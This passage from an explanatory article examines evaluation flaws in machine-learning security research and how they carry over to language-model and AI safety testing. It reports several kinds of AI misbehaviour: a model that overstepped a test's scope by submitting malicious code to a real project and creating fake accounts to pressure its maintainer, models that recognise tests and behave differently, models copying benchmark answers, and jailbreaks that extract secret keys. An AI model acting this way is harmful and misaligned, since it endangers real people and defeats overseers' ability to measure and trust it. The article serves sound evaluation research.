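Any such count depends on the reviewers' judgement. In the 2026 study, two reviewers gave the same verdict 81.5% of the time before discussion. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.712, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was below 0.60 for whether researchers had properly handled information hidden from the agent, but close to 0.80 for missing hyperparameters and missing repeat runs, which a reader can check fairly directly. The figures on reproduction are therefore among the most reliable in the study.

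Outsiders can check these verdicts only by repeating the reviews. McFadden and colleagues list the 66 papers they reviewed but, to keep the exercise constructive, do not publish the verdict on each. The sample includes some of their own papers, one of which Pierazzi co-wrote. Neither review chose its papers at random, so the percentages describe prominent work in these fields rather than security research as a whole. Even if the 30 papers in "Dos and Don'ts" had been a random sample, the 60% figure for sampling bias would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

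A pitfall also doesn't show that a paper's conclusion is false. Each pitfall adds one to the count, although unreported hyperparameters don't change a score and testing on data the model has already seen can make the score worthless. Some pitfalls are unavoidable, as when it would be unethical to try an attack on real users. In *Taking the Red Pill*, a 2023 magazine article, Arp, Quiring and colleagues advise researchers to fix the pitfalls they can and openly acknowledge the rest.

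A flaw can even make a system look worse than it is. McFadden and colleagues re-ran Link, an agent that looks for places where a website would run an attacker's script. Link's description of its progress did not distinguish between some situations, for example because it used one entry for several kinds of web-page element. When McFadden and colleagues gave each kind its own entry, the share of vulnerabilities found rose from 75.2% to 85.3%, averaged over 20 runs.

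They call this a significant improvement, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (59.4% to 90.9% before the repair, 76.7% to 94.0% after). Those intervals imply a gain of about 10 percentage points, give or take 17. The repair may well have helped, but confirming that would take more runs.

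## How have other researchers responded, and do AI safety evaluations share these flaws?

Arp and colleagues surveyed 135 authors from the 30 papers they had reviewed for "Dos and Don'ts". Forty-nine replied (36%), representing 13 of the papers. All accepted that their paper might suffer from at least one pitfall. They admitted to 2.77 on average, slightly below the minimum of three that Arp and colleagues had found in any paper.

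The authors rated three statements about each pitfall on a five-point scale: that it might affect their paper, that it is frequent in security papers, and that it is usually easy to avoid. On average, they agreed with the reviewers' findings 63% of the time. The ratings don't show why they disagreed in the other cases. No author replied for 17 of the papers, and those who thought the review unfair may have been less willing to take part.

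They were more willing to see flaws in the field as a whole. In 92% of responses they said lab-only evaluation was frequent, and in 77% they said the same of the base rate fallacy, although the reviewers had found that fallacy fully present in only 10% of the papers. The 92% and 77% correspond to 12 and 10 out of 13, so they probably count papers rather than people.

Of the respondents, 44% neither agreed nor disagreed that data snooping is easy to avoid. Arp and colleagues conclude that the field needs clearer definitions. But the answer may also depend on the case, since researchers can easily sort apps by date but can't easily forget what earlier papers revealed about a famous dataset.

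### A dataset that breaks one of the rules

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) confirm TESSERACT's main finding but deliberately depart from its 10% malware share. Their dataset has 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They aimed for equal numbers of malware and goodware each year, but some years had too little malware, so it makes up about 37% of the dataset.

They trained four standard classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for testing. The results for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, were:

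| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | False alarms on goodware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The class mix can't explain the rise in missed malware, but it affects the first F1 score. If 10% of the samples were malware and the error rates stayed the same, LightGBM would score about 0.88 instead of 0.97.

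Haque and colleagues argue that unbalanced data can skew what a model learns, and that a balanced collection covers more malware families. These arguments mostly concern training data, where TESSERACT allows any mix of malware and benign software, and are weaker reasons for balancing the test data.

Their procedure may also involve some data snooping. They appear to have chosen one list of 4,561 features using training data from all years, so a detector trained on apps from 2013 and 2014 would use features selected partly using later apps. It is hard to tell whether this raised or lowered the scores.

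Chow and colleagues, including Pierazzi, reply that LAMDA does not resolve the newer biases they identified. They point out that LAMDA dates apps by when AndroZoo collected them and counts an app as malware once four antivirus engines flag it.

Their evidence on dates is fairly strong. They compared AndroZoo's collection dates with Google Play's upload dates for 2021–23 and found a mismatch between 0.61 and 0.90, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no better than random dates. The evidence on the threshold is mixed, because lowering it clearly reduced scores on only one of their two datasets.

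Researchers can fix part of this themselves by discarding malware from LAMDA until it makes up 10% of the test data, and by using each app's hash (a unique fingerprint) to look up other dates in AndroZoo.

### Peer review and familiar datasets

Giovanni Apruzzese puts part of the blame on reviewers. In a 2022 talk abstract, which Biggio and colleagues published alongside Pierazzi's, he argues that superficial reviews and the constant reuse of benchmark datasets make each other worse. Reviewers get used to the standard datasets and stop asking how they were collected, but they scrutinize papers that use unfamiliar data much more closely.

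Apruzzese's example is one of his own papers, which top security conferences rejected four times. Reviewers repeatedly complained that it lacked details about its datasets, but those details were in the appendix, which he suspects no reviewer read. He calls the talk "very informal" and bases it on personal experience, so it illustrates how the problem could arise but not how often it does.

In "Dos and Don'ts", Arp and colleagues recommend supplementing well-known datasets with more recent data, but Apruzzese says reviewers treat this kind of evidence with the most suspicion. If he is right, researchers who follow the recommendation could have more papers rejected.

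### From malware detectors to language models

Arp, Erwin Quiring and Christian Wressnegger, who co-wrote "Dos and Don'ts", later joined twelve other researchers to study large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their paper, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), reviewed 72 papers from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Pierazzi is not an author, so the paper's conclusions are not evidence of his views on AI safety.

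The reviewers looked for nine pitfalls and found at least one, fully or partly present, in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the cases. That figure includes pitfalls the reviewers thought likely but couldn't confirm.

In the review's fourteen papers on the safety of generative AI, 19.8% of the possible pitfalls were fully present, or about 1.8 per paper. The share was 27.8% for papers on repairing vulnerable code and 15.3% for papers on fuzzing, which means running a program on many unusual inputs to find bugs. By this measure, safety research was not unusually careless or careful. The reviewers' initial agreement was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.55, so small differences between topics mean little.

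The most common pitfall, fully present in 73.6% of papers, was failing to identify the exact model. None of the authors discussed it. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so a second team may unknowingly test a different system.

To test how much the model version matters, Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published method for detecting hateful tweets. The original paper named the model only as GPT-4. The method caught 82% of the hateful tweets with one version of GPT-4 and 41% with another. Better instructions might have narrowed the gap, but readers couldn't have known which version to use.

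The new review also found a flaw seen in the earlier case studies, where VulDeePecker had cut code into pieces too short to show whether it was safe. Eight of the review's 15 papers on vulnerability detection used at least one model that could process no more than 512 tokens (words or fragments of code) at once. In three widely used datasets, 49.3% of the vulnerable functions were longer than that.

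### When the answers are in the training data

For a language model, data snooping can happen before evaluation begins, because developers train these models on huge amounts of internet text that may include the test questions and their answers. This is called benchmark contamination. Evertz and colleagues list data leakage among the familiar machine-learning problems that language models make worse.

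They measured its effect by leaking test data on purpose. They trained a code model on each of three vulnerability datasets, first keeping the test examples separate and then adding them to the training data in steps of 20% until all were included. F1 rose almost in a straight line, with the first 20% adding between 0.08 and 0.11.

Leakage is harder to establish in a commercial model. Evertz and colleagues gave seven models the first half of each of 100 code functions and 100 descriptions of code changes from PrimeVul, one of the three datasets. None of the models completed any of them, even approximately. PrimeVul draws on well-known public projects, so a reviewer might reasonably have guessed that the models had been trained on it. The result is therefore a reason for caution about the 37.5% of papers that the reviewers marked as "likely" to have leakage. However, a model could learn something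 useful from an example without being able to reproduce it.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* gave clear examples of contamination. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from public software projects. A model has to fix each bug, and automatic tests check the result. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. In one case, Google's model needed only the task's ID number.

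OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that one of its older models did not reliably solve. It found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. If nobody could fairly solve those 82 tasks, the highest legitimate score on the benchmark would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

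OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

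These tests measure coding ability, but OpenAI also uses such results in its safety decisions. The closest parallel to malware research is the remedy Evertz and colleagues recommend, which is to test a model on data from after its training data ends. This applies TESSERACT's first rule to language models.

The two fields also differ. A malware researcher usually controls both the training set and the test set and can sort them by date, but someone testing a commercial language model often can't see what it was trained on. Malware detectors become outdated because malware changes, while a public benchmark can become too easy because its answers spread. Some language models can also search a project's records for the answer during a test, which malware detectors can't do.

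Security and AI safety evaluations can also differ in which error is more dangerous. An inflated score for a malware detector gives its users false confidence. When a company tests a model for a dangerous ability, a score that is too low is the greater risk, because the company may then release the model with too few safeguards. Tests that reject correct answers, as many in OpenAI's audit did, lower scores.

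### Models that treat a test as a simulation

An AI model can respond to signs that it is being tested, much as some malware stops running when it detects a sandbox. This complicates safety evaluation, as a recent incident shows.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and that the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software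 project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute says the incident caused no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

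Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count a model's attacks on people who seem to be simulated as important evidence of a failure, although one could object that such attacks are weak evidence of how it would treat real people. The original incident supports their recommendation, because Mythos 5 had reasoned in the same way when the people were real.

Good behaviour in a test can be just as hard to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its score won't predict how it behaves in use.

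The comparison with malware research is an interpretation, not the institute's own argument, and it holds only in part. Malware changes over time and evades analysis, but the detector that researchers are scoring does not recognise that it is being tested. An AI model in a safety evaluation may do so, and in that respect it is more like the malware in the sandbox than the detector.

Suspecting a test affects AI models less predictably than detecting a sandbox affects malware. Malware that detects a sandbox tends to go quiet, so it looks less harmful than it is. Mythos 5 attacked while reasoning that its targets weren't real, but a different model might behave better if it suspected a test. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model's real behaviour will be either better or worse than its measured behaviour.

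Making a test more realistic can also create risks. Arp and colleagues say researchers should ideally deploy a system to find problems that laboratory tests miss, but they accept that ethics and privacy sometimes prevent this. The institute's test reached real people because it was connected to the outside world. Anthropic says internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests. This makes the tests safer but less like real use.

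### Resistance to weak attacks

A system can also look secure because nobody has attacked it well. At the 2022 Dagstuhl seminar, Antonio Emanuele Cinà and Maura Pintor warned that many defences for machine-learning models had seemed more robust than they were. The attacks used to test them had failed for reasons unrelated to the defence, and more rigorous attacks later broke them. This is a form of the poor threat models that Arp and colleagues describe.

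Evertz and colleagues found a related problem in tests of language models. They gave each model a secret key with instructions not to reveal it, then made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 kinds of attack, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and another in 16.1%. With 1,000 attempts on each version, that gap is far too large to be due to chance.

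For models that anyone can download, the result also depended on quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Llama 3.1 revealed the key in 21.2% of attempts at full precision, 10.0% with 8-bit numbers and 32.3% with 2-bit numbers. Heavy compression often made models more vulnerable, but one copy of Llama 2 was most resistant at 2 bits. A safety result for one version of a model may therefore not hold for a compressed copy.

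All the models in this experiment are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The rates also come from a fixed set of attacks, whereas Arp and colleagues advise researchers to assume an attacker who adapts to the system. The lowest rate in the test was 0.1%, for a version of GPT-4o. Even if that were the true rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting the key at least once.

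Evertz and colleagues apply the criticism directly to AI safety. They warn that vague or badly formatted prompts can lead evaluators to miss failures or overstate a model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended.

The comparison with malware is weaker when researchers have to decide whether an attack worked. Someone who disguises a malicious app has to keep it working, and researchers can run the app to check. The secret-key test has a similarly clear answer, because the key either appears in the output or doesn't. In many jailbreak studies, researchers instead have to decide whether a reply is harmful, and they often use another language model as the judge. If they don't check its judgments against human ones, they can mistake its errors for a change in the tested model's safety.
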